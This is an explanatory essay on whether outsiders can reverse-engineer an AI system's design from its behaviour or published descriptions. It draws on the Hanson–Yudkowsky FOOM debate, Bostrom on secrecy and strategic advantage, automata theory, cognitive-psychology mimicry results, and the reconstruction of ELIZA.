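# Can the design of an AI system be inferred from its description or from using it?

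## What does the claim say, and who has relied on it?

Reverse engineering means working out how something was made from the finished product or from what its makers have published about it. Artificial intelligence (AI) companies sell access to their systems and write about them, often at length, but keep much of the design to themselves. Firms with trade secrets and governments worried about foreign rivals care whether outsiders can learn how such a system was designed by using it or reading about it. The question also bears on an older dispute over whether one AI project could get far ahead of all the others.

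One possible position is that outsiders cannot work out a new AI design from what a program does or from what people write about it, so a project that keeps its design secret reveals almost none of its insight.

That position holds that neither a system's outputs nor descriptions of it reveal its design. A description here is anything written about the system short of its full code, such as a paper, manual, technical report or announcement. If so, a project that guards its code would leak little, and keeping the design secret would therefore protect the project's lead.

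The inferences are weaker than they look. A design can get out through staff who change jobs or thieves who copy files, even if no output or paper reveals it. A rival may also arrive at the same idea without any information from the people who had it first (independent rediscovery), or get equally good results from a different design. In both cases the original developer loses its lead even though its secret hasn't leaked.

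The claim also depends on what "cannot" means. In the strong sense, the design is not identifiable, because the available evidence could not single out one mechanism among the alternatives, even in principle. In the weak sense, inferring the design just takes a long time. The weak sense is enough for strategists. If a rival needs three years to reconstruct a design and the leader needs one year to make its position unassailable, the secret has lasted long enough, even though a patient outsider could have found it out.

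### What counts as the design

The makers of an email program's junk-mail filter have to choose a paradigm, a general approach to building AI. They could write rules by hand, such as moving any message that mentions a lottery prize, or have a program learn from a few million messages that users have already sorted. If they choose learning, the filter's architecture is the arrangement of its parts and computations, as distinct from what it has learned. One part splits a message into words, a table holds one number per word, and another part adds up the numbers for the message's words and moves the message to the junk folder if the total is above a threshold. The numbers in the table come from the training data. A neural network is a far larger arrangement of simple computing units with adjustable connections. Its learned numbers are called weights, and the weights and architecture together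 determine what the network does.

The arrangement may be based on a cognitive model, the account of how thinking works that the designers built into the program. Here the model might be that people recognise junk by weighing many small clues, none of them decisive. An insight is a compact piece of design knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve. The filter's makers had the insight that they could treat every word as a separate piece of evidence, estimate its strength by counting, and add up the results. The same method sorts news stories by topic and support requests by department. Someone who only uses the filter sees which messages land in the junk folder, and a long enough list of hand-written rules could sort them the same way.

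A competitor might want to copy this filter's behaviour, learn its specifications, or understand the idea behind it. To copy its behaviour, the competitor can collect a hundred thousand of its verdicts and train a new filter to match them. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation, and it requires no knowledge of the design. The specifications are facts such as the number of words in the table or the amount of mail used to build it. Understanding the idea means knowing why adding up the evidence of single words works, when it will fail, and what else it is good for.

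The claim is about understanding the idea, so neither a perfect imitation of the filter nor an exact count of the table's entries would refute it. The inference that a secret design protects a developer's lead is easier to challenge, because customers pay for how a system behaves. A rival that copies the behaviour well without understanding the design has caught up in the market for now, but it will have a problem when the leader releases something new.

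### How much a rival can see

Outsiders usually have some information about an AI system, but not all of it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom treated openness as a matter of degree along several dimensions, including science, source code, data and capabilities. He pointed out that even the most open laboratories of the day could have been more open, for example by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices. The kinds of access that matter to a rival trying to reconstruct a design are roughly as follows.

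| Access | What the rival has | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | News that a system exists and what it can do | Knowledge of feasibility: that the thing can be done, but not how |
| Paper or manual | The makers' own account, short of the full code | The main parts and some of the reasoning, usually without the tacit knowledge |
| Black-box access | A way to give inputs and see outputs, with no view of the internals | Examples of behaviour, sometimes with a reasoning trace |
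| Logits and timing | The scores a language model gives to every possible next token before it picks one, and how long replies take | Numbers from which to estimate some specifications |
| Code | The program that builds and runs the system | The architecture, though not what the system has learned |
| Weights | The learned numbers | Together with the architecture, a working copy |

A token is a word or a piece of one. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Companies often hide this text from users. Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not written down, and may be unable to write down.

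Each step down the table brings a rival closer to a working copy of the system, but does not always improve their understanding of it. Someone with stolen code and weights can run the system, given the hardware, without knowing why it works, while a clear four-page paper can explain the idea to people who never use the system.

A post from the Future of Life Institute divides the information differently, into technical matters (papers, data, source code) and strategic ones (goals, forecasts, the composition of ethics boards). The claim concerns only technical information, but the division raises a problem for anyone who wants a laboratory to be open about one kind and closed about the other. Bostrom favoured telling outsiders about a project's plans and goals, was more guarded about its capabilities, and was warier still of publishing its science and code close to the arrival of very advanced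 AI. He added that separate policies make sense to the extent that a project can be open in one respect without revealing much in another. The dispute is over whether an honest announcement of what a system can do also reveals how it does it.

### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

A well-known version of the dispute over leads took place in late 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias, between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of a research group then named the Singularity Institute. They debated what Yudkowsky called FOOM, in which an AI improves its own design, uses the better design to improve itself again, and within weeks or hours becomes far more capable than anything else in existence. Much of the dispute depended on whether improvements made in one place would spread.

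Hanson (2008) proposed a standard for such arguments in *Test Near, Apply Far*, published on 3 December. He argued that because new abstractions are easy to invent, people should test them on nearby cases, where there is plenty to check them against, before applying them to a distant future. Yudkowsky replied the next day that history often fits more than one abstraction equally well, so passing such a test proves less than it seems to. The claim about secret designs should be tested in the same way, on old AI programs, guarded trade secrets and commercial models. Yudkowsky's caution applies too, because a secret may have lasted for reasons other than the difficulty of reverse engineering.

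Yudkowsky made his own argument about spread in *Permitted Possibilities, and Locality*, also of 3 December. He began by describing the future he took Hanson to expect, while warning that he might be misrepresenting it. In that future, many specialised AIs trade knowledge and skills, so the whole economy speeds up together and no single system gets far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky thought the trading would fail. If two AIs see an apple for the first time and each forms its own concept of it, their thoughts are in effect in different languages, even when both run the same code. The barrier is much higher between different architectures, and he held that it applies to changes in code as well as to learned knowledge. He concluded that so long as AI projects remained as incompatible as those of 2008, "any self-improvements will definitely stay put, not spread."

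This is close to the claim about secrecy, but Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that *want* to share and cannot, because their parts are incompatible. He did not say in the essay that a human competitor would be unable to work out a design by using a system or reading about it. His argument goes further than the claim in one respect, since the barrier would remain even if the rival had the full code. But incompatible parts would not stop a rival that obtained a better design from discarding its own system and building the better one from scratch. Yudkowsky also wrote that abstract insights, such as a new general algorithm for a task that many systems perform, would be easier to share than code, although he observed that only a few algorithms had been widely adopted in the AI field of his day.

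Hanson replied three days later in *Shared AI Wins*. He wrote that almost every new technology first appears in many forms and then converges on what later seems the obvious one. His examples of forms that did not become standard included steam-powered cars and pneumatic-tube mail. He argued that visionaries build incompatible systems because they are visionaries, while commercial developers work hard to match standards. Once developers share standards, he argued, a group that shares its improvements outpaces a loner who starts from scratch.

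The closest thing to a discussion of leaks is in Kaj Sotala's later summary of the debate. It reports Hanson's list of fifteen factors that affect how far the best competitor outdoes the others. One is "info leaks". The more competitors can find out about each other's efforts, the more they copy the best, and the smaller the gaps. Shared standards make a leak easier to understand and use. Gaps widen when design is lumpy, meaning that quality depends on a few crucial choices. In these terms, the claim is that leaks are close to nil, which would lead to a big lead only if design is also lumpy.

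Sotala also quotes Hanson on whole-brain emulations, which are scans of human brains that run on computers. Hanson thought they were more likely to succeed in the near term than hand-crafted AI. He expected the leading project to start selling emulated workers as soon as they cost well below human wages. Even if sales risked more leaks, "the vast revenue would likely be irresistible." He could not imagine many different approaches to emulation, so he doubted the leader could be much more than a year ahead. Hanson evidently assumed that selling a product can reveal something about it, but he did not explain what a buyer would learn or how, and a scanned brain is an unusual product. The remark is weak evidence about reverse engineering. It is more useful on incentives, since a project that wants revenue from its best system has to let strangers use it.

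The disagreement behind all this was about how much architecture matters. By architecture Hanson meant the most important and least modular features of a system, and by content its many small modular ones. He thought a system's effectiveness depended mostly on content, a lesson he took from Douglas Lenat's experience with the early program Eurisko. To illustrate the opposite case, he imagined twenty deep insights in a row, each doubling a system's effectiveness, which would multiply it by 2²⁰, or about a million. He thought even that would not let one AI take over the world, and he had seen no sign of such a run of insights in AI research. If Hanson was right about content, the claim could be true but matter rather little, because the architecture that outsiders cannot work out would not be the main source of a system's effectiveness.

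*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate's predictions, judges Hanson right about sharing. AI architectures converged on neural networks, and largely on one type, the transformer. An improvement to transformers now helps with speech, text and images, and engineers can sometimes merge two models that share an architecture and training data by averaging their weights.

That result counts against Yudkowsky's argument from incompatible architectures. It is weaker evidence about secrecy, because much of the convergence took place in the open. Bostrom noted in 2017 that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online. The result doesn't show whether ideas would have spread among researchers who didn't publish, although a shared architecture does mean that a trick leaked from one laboratory will probably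 work in another.

### What a secret is worth to the leader

People usually describe the stakes as Bostrom did in his book *Superintelligence*. Katja Grace (2014) summarised the relevant chapter for a reading group in *Superintelligence 7*. A project has a "decisive strategic advantage" when its technological and other advantages are enough for it to dominate the world completely. It gains one if it gets far enough ahead of the next project, which depends on, among other things, how fast AI improves at the critical stage and how readily ideas spread. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead.

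Secrecy that lengthens a leader's head start from two months to six matters little if capability grows slowly, but a great deal if it grows quickly. If capability doubles once a year, a follower six months behind on the same path has about 71 per cent of the leader's capability. If it doubles every month, the follower has one sixty-fourth.

Bostrom also saw the gap as room for caution. Suppose the safety work on a very advanced system takes another six months after the rest is finished, or the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. A project with a comfortable lead can accept the delay or the slower system, but one with close rivals may lose its place to someone less careful. Openness about algorithms removes this room, because competitors then differ mainly in computing power and data. It also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise the benefits. Keeping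 the algorithms secret, if the secret held, would therefore allow more time for safety work but also concentrate power.

Bostrom relied on something like the claim without arguing for it. In his closed case, every developer must make all the relevant discoveries in-house. He also considered that a project might publish freely in the early years and close up near the end, which works only if outsiders cannot recover the later ideas from the product. He was more careful about the converse, that a lasting lead shows someone kept a secret. He wrote that copying and implementing an idea takes time and effort, so its originator may have an effective monopoly for a while even after telling everyone.

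Different levels of access came up in Grace's reading group when a commenter named Larks objected to Bostrom's suggestion that a project which closely monitored the leader would still need months to change its approach. Larks asked why a project that had the leader's code would not simply run it or set a team to reverse-engineer it. Another commenter pointed out that the passage did not mention code, and Larks conceded that Bostrom may have had less access in mind. Years later, Daniel Filan added two possible obstacles unrelated to understanding the idea: a rival might take a while to accept that its own technology was going to lose, and the code might suit only the leader's hardware.

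Paul Christiano, in a guest contribution to the same post, doubted that such a lead would be worth so much. He argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with an advantage will normally sell or lease it because a technology is more useful when it is deployed more widely. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Sotala made a related point using Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a fraction *f* of a group's performance depends on one capability, and the group makes that capability *n* times better, its overall performance improves by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If *f* is one half, even an unlimited improvement in that capability can at most double the group's output, because the rest depends on electricity, chips and whatever else the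 group buys from outside.

Later writers divide along the same lines. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that a project could gain a decisive lead even without a sudden jump in capability. *The free world must prevail*, from the essay series Situational Awareness, argues that China has a clear path to being competitive in advanced AI unless American laboratories drastically improve their security. Better security would preserve a lead only if a rival could not quickly get the same knowledge from papers and products, or by its own research, so the advice assumes at least the weak form of the claim. RAND, the American research organisation, contrasts the view that rivals imitate and invest until early advantages erode with the view that the leader entrenches its position permanently. On the first view, the main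 uncertainty is how fast the technology spreads, and it would spread more slowly if outsiders took a long time to work out the design.

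## Can a system's behaviour reveal the mechanism behind it?

How long a competitor needs to reconstruct a system's design by using the system depends partly on whether its behaviour contains enough information to identify the design uniquely. Logicians and psychologists debated this question long before anyone sold access to a language model. An observer who cannot identify the design at first may be able to do so after ruling out some alternatives on other grounds, or after starting to record something new, such as how long each reply takes.

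### Moore's sealed machines

In *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956), the mathematician Edward F. Moore imagined an experimenter who can feed symbols into a machine and watch its output but cannot look inside. His machines are finite automata, which are always in one of a fixed number of states. The current state determines the output, and the current state and the next input together determine the next state. In *What Is Functionalism?*, the philosopher Ned Block gives the example of an automaton that reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It needs just two states and switches between them only when it reads a 1.

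Moore proved that no finite series of experiments is enough to identify an unknown machine, unless the experimenter has some other reason to rule out larger machines. For any such series, some other machine would have given exactly the same outputs but would behave differently in a test the experimenter has not run.

Suppose two boxes each have one button and one lamp. Box A has a single state, and its lamp is always green. Box B has 1,002 states, numbered from 0 to 1,001. It starts at 0, and each press moves it up by one. Its lamp is green in every state except the last, where it turns red and stays red. After 1,000 presses, a tester has seen only green from either box. On the next press, Box A shows green and Box B shows red. Seeing green on press 1,001 would therefore rule out Box B, but not a similar box with one more state.

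A limit on size changes the result. If two automata with *p* and *q* states behave differently, some sequence of at most *p* + *q* − 2 inputs will expose the difference. The states of both machines can first be grouped by output, which gives at least two groups. Any group in which the same input sends two members to different groups is then split, and this repeats until no group can be split. Each round of splitting adds at least one group, and there cannot be more groups than states, so there are at most *p* + *q* − 2 rounds. Each round corresponds to one more input. For the two boxes the limit is 1 + 1,002 − 2 = 1,001 presses, exactly the number needed.

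Knowing the limit helps less when there are more buttons. With two buttons, there are about 2 × 10³⁰¹ sequences of 1,001 presses, and the lamp might turn red after only one of them. A tester who doesn't know the sequence has no practical chance of finding it.

### Different workings, same answers

Still, with enough testing, someone could tell Box A from Box B, because they behave differently. It is harder for a rival to find out how a system works when machines with different mechanisms always behave the same way.

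David Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* discusses an example from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. A computer returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5, but 126 for 6. The rule is (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4)(*n* − 5) + *n*, and the product is zero for each of the first five inputs. So far, the example repeats Moore's point with numbers instead of lamps. But suppose the programmer then explains that the program's last step adds 2*n* − *n*, which no input could have distinguished from the *n* an observer would have guessed.

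Two programs are weakly equivalent if they always give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also pass through matching intermediate states in the same order. Buller points out that anything a computer can calculate, it can calculate in indefinitely many ways, so every program has weakly equivalent rivals. Flanagan accepts two weakly equivalent accounts of a program as genuine explanations, but Buller disagrees because they make incompatible claims about what happens between input and output.

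In that example, a rival who guessed wrong would have lost nothing of value. Block described larger differences in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). An engineer who wants a machine to draw inferences from English sentences could store the sentences in English and write rules that operate on English. The engineer could instead translate everything into an artificial language that makes the logical form explicit, which simplifies the rules but requires a translation step. Block imagined Martians who behave just as humans do, but whose minds differ from ours as if their designer had made a series of such choices differently.

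Block's best-known example is a machine that does no reasoning. Its programmers list every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list is enormous but finite, because there is a limit to how much anyone can type in an hour. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the interrogator replies with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C and types the fourth sentence of one of them. To give the machine a consistent personality, the programmers could write the replies that Block's imaginary Aunt Bertha would have given. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", even though it has a sensible reply to everything.

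Block was attacking a definition of intelligence, and not everyone accepts the attack. Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that the character of the machine's linguistic behaviour matters, not that of its internal processes. For reverse engineering, Block's example only has to show that a giant list and a thinking person could produce the same hour of conversation.

Nobody could build the list, though. If the interrogator had only 1,000 sentences to choose from at each turn, thirty turns would allow 10⁹⁰ different sequences of remarks, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle. A rival studying a product that runs on real computers can rule out the list and infer that the program works out its replies in some more compact way. The rival learns something about the mechanism, but a great many compact programs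 remain possible.

Probing also exposes some shallow designs. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words. It ranked "father" above "everybody", so it answered a remark containing both with a stock reply about fathers. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But the program rarely fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do.

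### Anderson's proof and its critics

In the 1970s psychologists disagreed about how the mind stores mental images. One side held that they are stored as something like pictures, and the other as propositions, which are abstract statements such as "line 1 meets line 2 at a right angle". In *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, John Anderson (1978) argued that behaviour alone could never decide between the two views.

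His proof divides a theory of the mind into parts. An encoding process *E* turns a stimulus *S* into an internal representation. A process *T* transforms the representation, perhaps many times over, and a decoding process *D* turns the result into a response. Suppose this theory uses pictures. Now take a function *f* that translates each picture into its own set of propositions without losing any detail, so that its inverse *f*⁻¹ can translate back. A second theory, which uses propositions, then has these processes (each formula reads from right to left):

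*E*\* = *f* · *E*

*T*\* = *f* · *T* · *f*⁻¹

*D*\* = *D* · *f*⁻¹

In the second theory, the mind encodes the stimulus as propositions. It transforms them by an operation equivalent to translating them into a picture, changing the picture and translating the result back. Each *f*⁻¹ cancels the *f* before it, so *D*\*(*T*\*(*E*\*(*S*))) = *D*(*T*(*E*(*S*))), and the two theories predict the same response to every stimulus. They also have the same number of steps, so if matching steps take the same time, they predict the same reaction times too.

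Anderson showed that the translation need not be as roundabout as it sounds. In one well-known experiment, people see a tilted letter and decide whether it is a normal R or a mirror image. On the picture theory, the mind stores the R as a grid of filled and empty squares and turns the grid a little at a time until the letter is upright. On the propositional theory, the mind stores the R as a list of lines, lengths and angles, and adds a few degrees to the angles at each step. Both theories predict that people take longer when the letter is more tilted. Anderson thought the propositional theory was, if anything, more plausible.

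The proof holds only if the second representation preserves every distinction that the first one makes, so a theory that discards details cannot imitate one that keeps them. Anderson also stressed that an experiment that refutes a theory refutes all its equivalents. An outsider can therefore use behaviour to rule out whole families of designs, even if the family that survives has many members.

Frederick Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that the theorem did not support Anderson's conclusions. He accused Anderson of five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function links the corresponding states of rival theories. He also objected to giving propositional models equal credit just because they could account for data that supported image models. In his view, differences in representation can change performance qualitatively.

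Zenon Pylyshyn, who had been on the propositional side of the imagery dispute, also rejected Anderson's conclusion. In *Rules and Representations* (1988), a talk that restated his case, he compared two theories that correctly predict when each response will come. One calculates the time from an equation, while the other bases it on how many operations the mind has to carry out. Pylyshyn thought any working psychologist would prefer the second, because its timing follows from the mechanism. He also argued that a claim about mechanism can be definite even when nobody yet knows how to test it.

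Pylyshyn's example gives a good reason to prefer one theory, but it does not refute the proof, since Anderson's imitation also goes through the steps one by one. The proof is more vulnerable to objections about speed, because Anderson had to assume that the imitating mind could run its processes as fast as necessary to guarantee equal reaction times. He accepted that knowledge of the brain's physical workings might rule this out, but said psychologists did not have that knowledge. A rival studying a commercial AI system has more to go on, because engineers know roughly how fast the available chips are and what they cost to run. A design that would need a thousand times more computation than the system's price could cover is therefore not a serious candidate.

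Anderson considered other ways to settle the matter. Looking inside the brain would work if anyone could find an image or a proposition there. Parsimony favours a single kind of representation for everything, but he thought efficiency favours three, for visual, verbal and abstract information, much as the programming language INTERLISP had arrays, strings and lists. He concluded that such arguments might show how many kinds of representation the mind uses, but not what they are like.

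### Sternberg's line

How much timing can reveal became clear from a simple experiment. Saul Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, had people memorise a short list of one to six digits. About two seconds later they saw a single digit and said whether it had been on the list. The average response time rose in a straight line with the length of the list. Baylor University's *Lab 4. Searching Short-Term Memory*, a teaching text, gives the line as

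response time = 400 ms + 38 ms × number of digits on the list

The natural interpretation is that people compare the test digit with the remembered digits one at a time, taking 38 milliseconds for each, and spend the other 400 milliseconds seeing the digit and pressing a button. Sternberg estimated that people compare between 25 and 30 symbols per second.

Sternberg found that the line for yes answers rose as steeply as the line for no answers, as Corbin and Marquer explain in *Effect of a Simple Experimental Control*. If people stopped as soon as they found a match, they would check only (*n* + 1)/2 digits of an *n*-digit list on average when the answer was yes, so the line for yes answers would rise half as steeply. Sternberg concluded that people go through the whole list even after they have found the digit. Buller uses this result to warn against choosing the most efficient design that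 fits the behaviour, since the brain may not have used it.

But a mind that compares all the digits at once can produce the same line if it divides a fixed processing capacity equally among them. A single digit gets all the capacity and takes 38 milliseconds. With six digits, each gets a sixth of the capacity and takes six times as long, so all six comparisons finish together after 228 milliseconds. The slopes for yes and no are equal here too, because no comparison finishes early. A parallel search in which every comparison has its own capacity makes different predictions. For that model, the table assumes that each comparison takes a random (exponentially distributed) time averaging 38 milliseconds, and that people wait for the slowest one.

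| Digits on the list | One at a time, whole list | All at once, shared capacity | All at once, separate capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 438 ms | 438 ms | 438 ms |
| 2 | 476 ms | 476 ms | 457 ms |
| 4 | 552 ms | 552 ms | 479 ms |
| 6 | 628 ms | 628 ms | 493 ms |

Sternberg's straight line rules out this version of separate capacity. It cannot separate the serial search from the search with shared capacity.

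Serial and parallel searches can produce response times with the same spread as well as the same average. This happens, for example, if all comparison times are exponential and both searches have the same total capacity. The serial search makes one comparison at a time, at an average rate *v*. The parallel search divides its capacity equally among the comparisons still running, so when *k* remain, each has the rate *v*/*k*. The next one then finishes at the rate *k* × *v*/*k* = *v*, whatever *k* is, so the waits between completions have the same distribution in both models.

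The psychologist James Townsend did much of the work on such mimicry, but he did not think the question was hopeless. In *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* (1990), he complained that many studies claiming to settle it relied on weak experiments, and he set out better ones. One approach is to make two comparisons harder, first separately and then together. Suppose one change adds 20 milliseconds to the first comparison and another adds 30 to the second. If the mind makes the comparisons one after another, the two changes together add 50 milliseconds to the total. If it makes them at the same time and waits for both, and they originally took equally long, the changes add only 30, because the slower comparison determines the total. The test works only if making one comparison harder does not affect the other, which may not be true if they share capacity.

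Townsend and Fifić wrote in *Parallel versus serial processing and individual differences in high-speed search* that researchers had ruled out some serial and some parallel models, and that newer methods allowed strong tests. But with typical data, reasonable serial models had proved extremely difficult to distinguish from parallel models with limited capacity. In a review fifty years after the experiment, Sternberg still considered a serial search of the whole list the best explanation, according to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*.

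Mistakes also provide evidence about mechanism. White (2026) developed serial and parallel models that predict both errors and response times in tasks where people look for one or two targets. In a preprint of that work, White and Palmer report experiments with written words. When people judged the colour of the words, they responded faster to two targets than to one, which contradicts the standard serial model. When they judged the meaning, they responded more slowly to two targets, which fits either the serial model or some parallel ones. A well-chosen experiment can therefore rule out a mechanism for one task but leave the choice open for another.

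### What a learner can recover by asking questions

Sternberg could give his subjects only a limited number of tests. In *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (1987), the computer scientist Dana Angluin considered a learner with much better access to a finite automaton. The learner can feed in any string of symbols, restarting the automaton each time, and see the output. It can also propose a complete automaton and ask a teacher whether the proposal is right. If the proposal is wrong, the teacher supplies a string for which it and the real automaton give different outputs.

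The odd-or-even automaton, for example, outputs "even" before any input. It still outputs "even" after a 0 but outputs "odd" after a 1, so it must have at least two states. The learner then tries longer strings, and gets "odd" after 1 and 0, and "even" after 1 and 1. These results don't require a third state, so the learner proposes a two-state machine, and the teacher confirms it. In general, the algorithm treats two strings as leading to the same state until it finds a continuation after which the outputs differ. Each counterexample from the teacher reveals at least one new state. The number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the smallest machine that behaves this way and the length of the longest counterexample.

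Suppose the designer had instead written a program that counts the 1s from 0 to 999, returns to 0, and reports whether the count is odd. This program has 1,000 states, but Angluin's algorithm still returns the machine with two. No experiment can distinguish a count of 3 from a count of 5, and the algorithm adds a state only when an experiment requires one. The learner now has an exact copy of the behaviour but no information about the counter. This matters if the designer's next product reports whether the number of 1s is a multiple of five, because the designer can adapt the counter by changing one line, while the learner has to start again.

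Even so, the result is a serious objection to the claim that behaviour reveals nothing about the inside. The smallest equivalent machine is unique, apart from the names of its states, so behaviour does identify that much structure. Any program that reports odd and even correctly must distinguish at least two situations, whatever its designer intended. These numbers are specifications, and outsiders have recovered comparable ones, such as an internal dimension of a language model, through a commercial interface.

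A customer of an AI company has no teacher to confirm or correct a guess. The customer can only try more inputs, and may not find a rare trigger, like the one in Moore's boxes, in any practical number of tries. A language model that accepts 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can also receive about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ different texts of that length, and in principle each might lead to a different state. That is too many states to list, so anyone who wants to learn such a system has to assume something about its form first.

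### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

Anderson expected that looking inside the brain would settle his dispute. The neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a similar hope in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that engineers understand completely. It powered early home computers and, in a close variant, the Atari games console. Jonas and Kording simulated all its roughly 3,500 transistors while it ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and analysed the recordings as if the chip were a brain.

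Jonas and Kording borrowed one method from the study of brain damage, disabling the transistors one at a time and checking whether each of the three games still started. Some transistors were necessary for only one game. They warned against calling a transistor that only *Donkey Kong* needs a "*Donkey Kong* transistor", because a transistor does something elementary, such as taking part in an addition, and one game happens to depend on that operation where the others don't. They also looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the screen, averaged the activity of whole regions, and used statistics to reduce all the signals to a few main patterns. They found plenty of structure, including a trace of the chip's clock, but none of it explained how the processor fetches an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

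Methods that fail on a chip may still work on a brain. Brains tolerate the loss of single cells far better than a processor tolerates the loss of a transistor, and neuroscientists usually study damage to larger areas. The choice of games is another weakness. A good experimenter would give the chip simple tasks that differ in one respect, such as adding two numbers and then subtracting them, and use each result to plan the next test. Jonas and Kording instead applied standard analyses to three complicated programs, with no particular hypothesis about the chip. Their result is therefore good evidence that recording everything is not enough to understand a system, but it gives little reason to think that a determined engineer with the same access would fail.

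Enthusiasts in the Visual 6502 project built the simulation by reverse engineering the chip. They photographed its layers under a microscope and reconstructed a working copy of the circuit from the pictures. They could also make sense of the circuit, because they already knew what registers, clocks and instruction decoders were and had some idea where to look for them.

### What the observer already believes

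Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, makes this dependence on prior knowledge exact. For two candidate designs A and B and a piece of evidence *E*, it is

P(A | *E*) / P(B | *E*) = [P(*E* | A) / P(*E* | B)] × [P(A) / P(B)]

The left side is the odds of A against B after considering the evidence, and the last factor is the odds beforehand. The middle factor compares how probable the observation was under each design. If it was equally probable under both, that factor is 1 and the odds don't change. Buller similarly counts data as relevant only if they favour at least one of the competing theories over another.

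Suppose a system's design is either A, an improved version of a widely used method, or B, a new paradigm. An expert puts the odds at 99 to 1 in favour of A, reasonably, since most new systems are improved versions of old ones. Running 10,000 tests whose results both designs predict equally well leaves those odds unchanged. If the expert then finds a pattern in the timing that is ten times as likely under B as under A, the odds fall to 9.9 to 1, still in favour of A. A second, independent finding of the same strength makes them about even. An expert who stopped after the first finding would have good reason to conclude, with some confidence, that the system was a variation on known methods.

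That expert had B on the list. An expert who has never thought of the new paradigm cannot assign odds to it, and no evidence can raise the odds of a design that is missing from the calculation. At most, the expert will find that every design on the list fits badly, for instance because the system does things that no known method could do at that price. The expert then has reason to suspect something new without learning what it is. Similarly, how well outsiders could guess the way OpenAI trained o1, its first reasoning model, depended heavily on whether they were already considering the right method.

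Prior ideas also determine which experiments a rival thinks of running. A competitor who suspects that the junk-mail filter adds up clues can test the idea in an afternoon. They choose two words that are each a little suspicious, send one message with the first, one with the second and one with both, and see whether only the last lands in the junk folder. They then repeat the test with other pairs and with groups of three. These messages are easy to send, but a competitor who has only ever written rules by hand and has never thought of adding up evidence has no reason to send them, because they can explain each verdict by adding another rule.

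## How much of a program's design survives in a written description?

A competitor who has never thought of adding up the evidence from individual words could get the idea from one sentence in a paper about the junk-mail filter. A written description can therefore supply a candidate design to test, which testing the program may never produce. But it can also omit details the design needs to work, or make the program sound more general than it is. One can find out how much a description preserves by comparing the original program with what readers built from the description. This comparison has become possible for a few early AI programs because enthusiasts found the original code decades later.

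### ELIZA

ELIZA was the imitation psychiatrist that Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary wanted to talk to in private. Weizenbaum wrote the program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the early 1960s and described it in a 1966 journal article. ELIZA takes its language rules from a separate file called a script, and the script named DOCTOR makes it talk like a psychiatrist. The script assigns every rule to a keyword and also ranks the keywords, and ELIZA uses these ranks to choose between them.

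*ELIZA Reanimated* (Lane, Hay and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the rule for the keyword DREAMT. The rule starts with a decomposition pattern, (0 YOU DREAMT 0), in which each 0 matches any number of words, including none. If a user types "I dreamt the house burned down", ELIZA changes "I" to "you" and splits the sentence into four numbered parts. Part 1, the text before "you", is empty in this case. Parts 2 and 3 are "you" and "dreamt", and part 4 is "the house burned down".

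A reassembly rule then builds the reply. One rule for DREAMT is HAVE YOU DREAMT 4 BEFORE, where 4 stands for the fourth part, so ELIZA replies "Have you dreamt the house burned down before". A keyword can have several reassembly rules, which ELIZA uses in turn to avoid repeating the same reply.

To demonstrate how ELIZA ranks keywords, Lane and colleagues added a rule for the keyword HI that answered with "goodbye" and the rest of the sentence. When they typed "hi to all my friends", ELIZA skipped the greeting and replied about the friends, because MY had a higher rank. When they raised the rank of HI to 9 and typed the same sentence, ELIZA answered "GOODBYE TO ALL YOUR FRIENDS".

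Weizenbaum's article included the whole DOCTOR script but not the program's code, and other people rebuilt ELIZA from it. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the research company BBN who wanted to learn the programming language Lisp, read the article and wrote a near copy of ELIZA in Lisp. His version spread over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and became the one most academics knew. For about fifty years people believed that Weizenbaum had also used Lisp, but he had used a language called MAD-SLIP. Much later, Anthony Hay studied the article closely and wrote a version in C++, which Lane and colleagues, Hay among them, consider the best clone they know of.

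In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written a popular imitation of ELIZA, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The code lacked a few features that Weizenbaum had described in the article, including a way of falling back on another keyword. But when Lane and colleagues ran it with the published script on a simulated 1960s computer, it reproduced the conversation printed in the article in all but two places, both involving the missing features.

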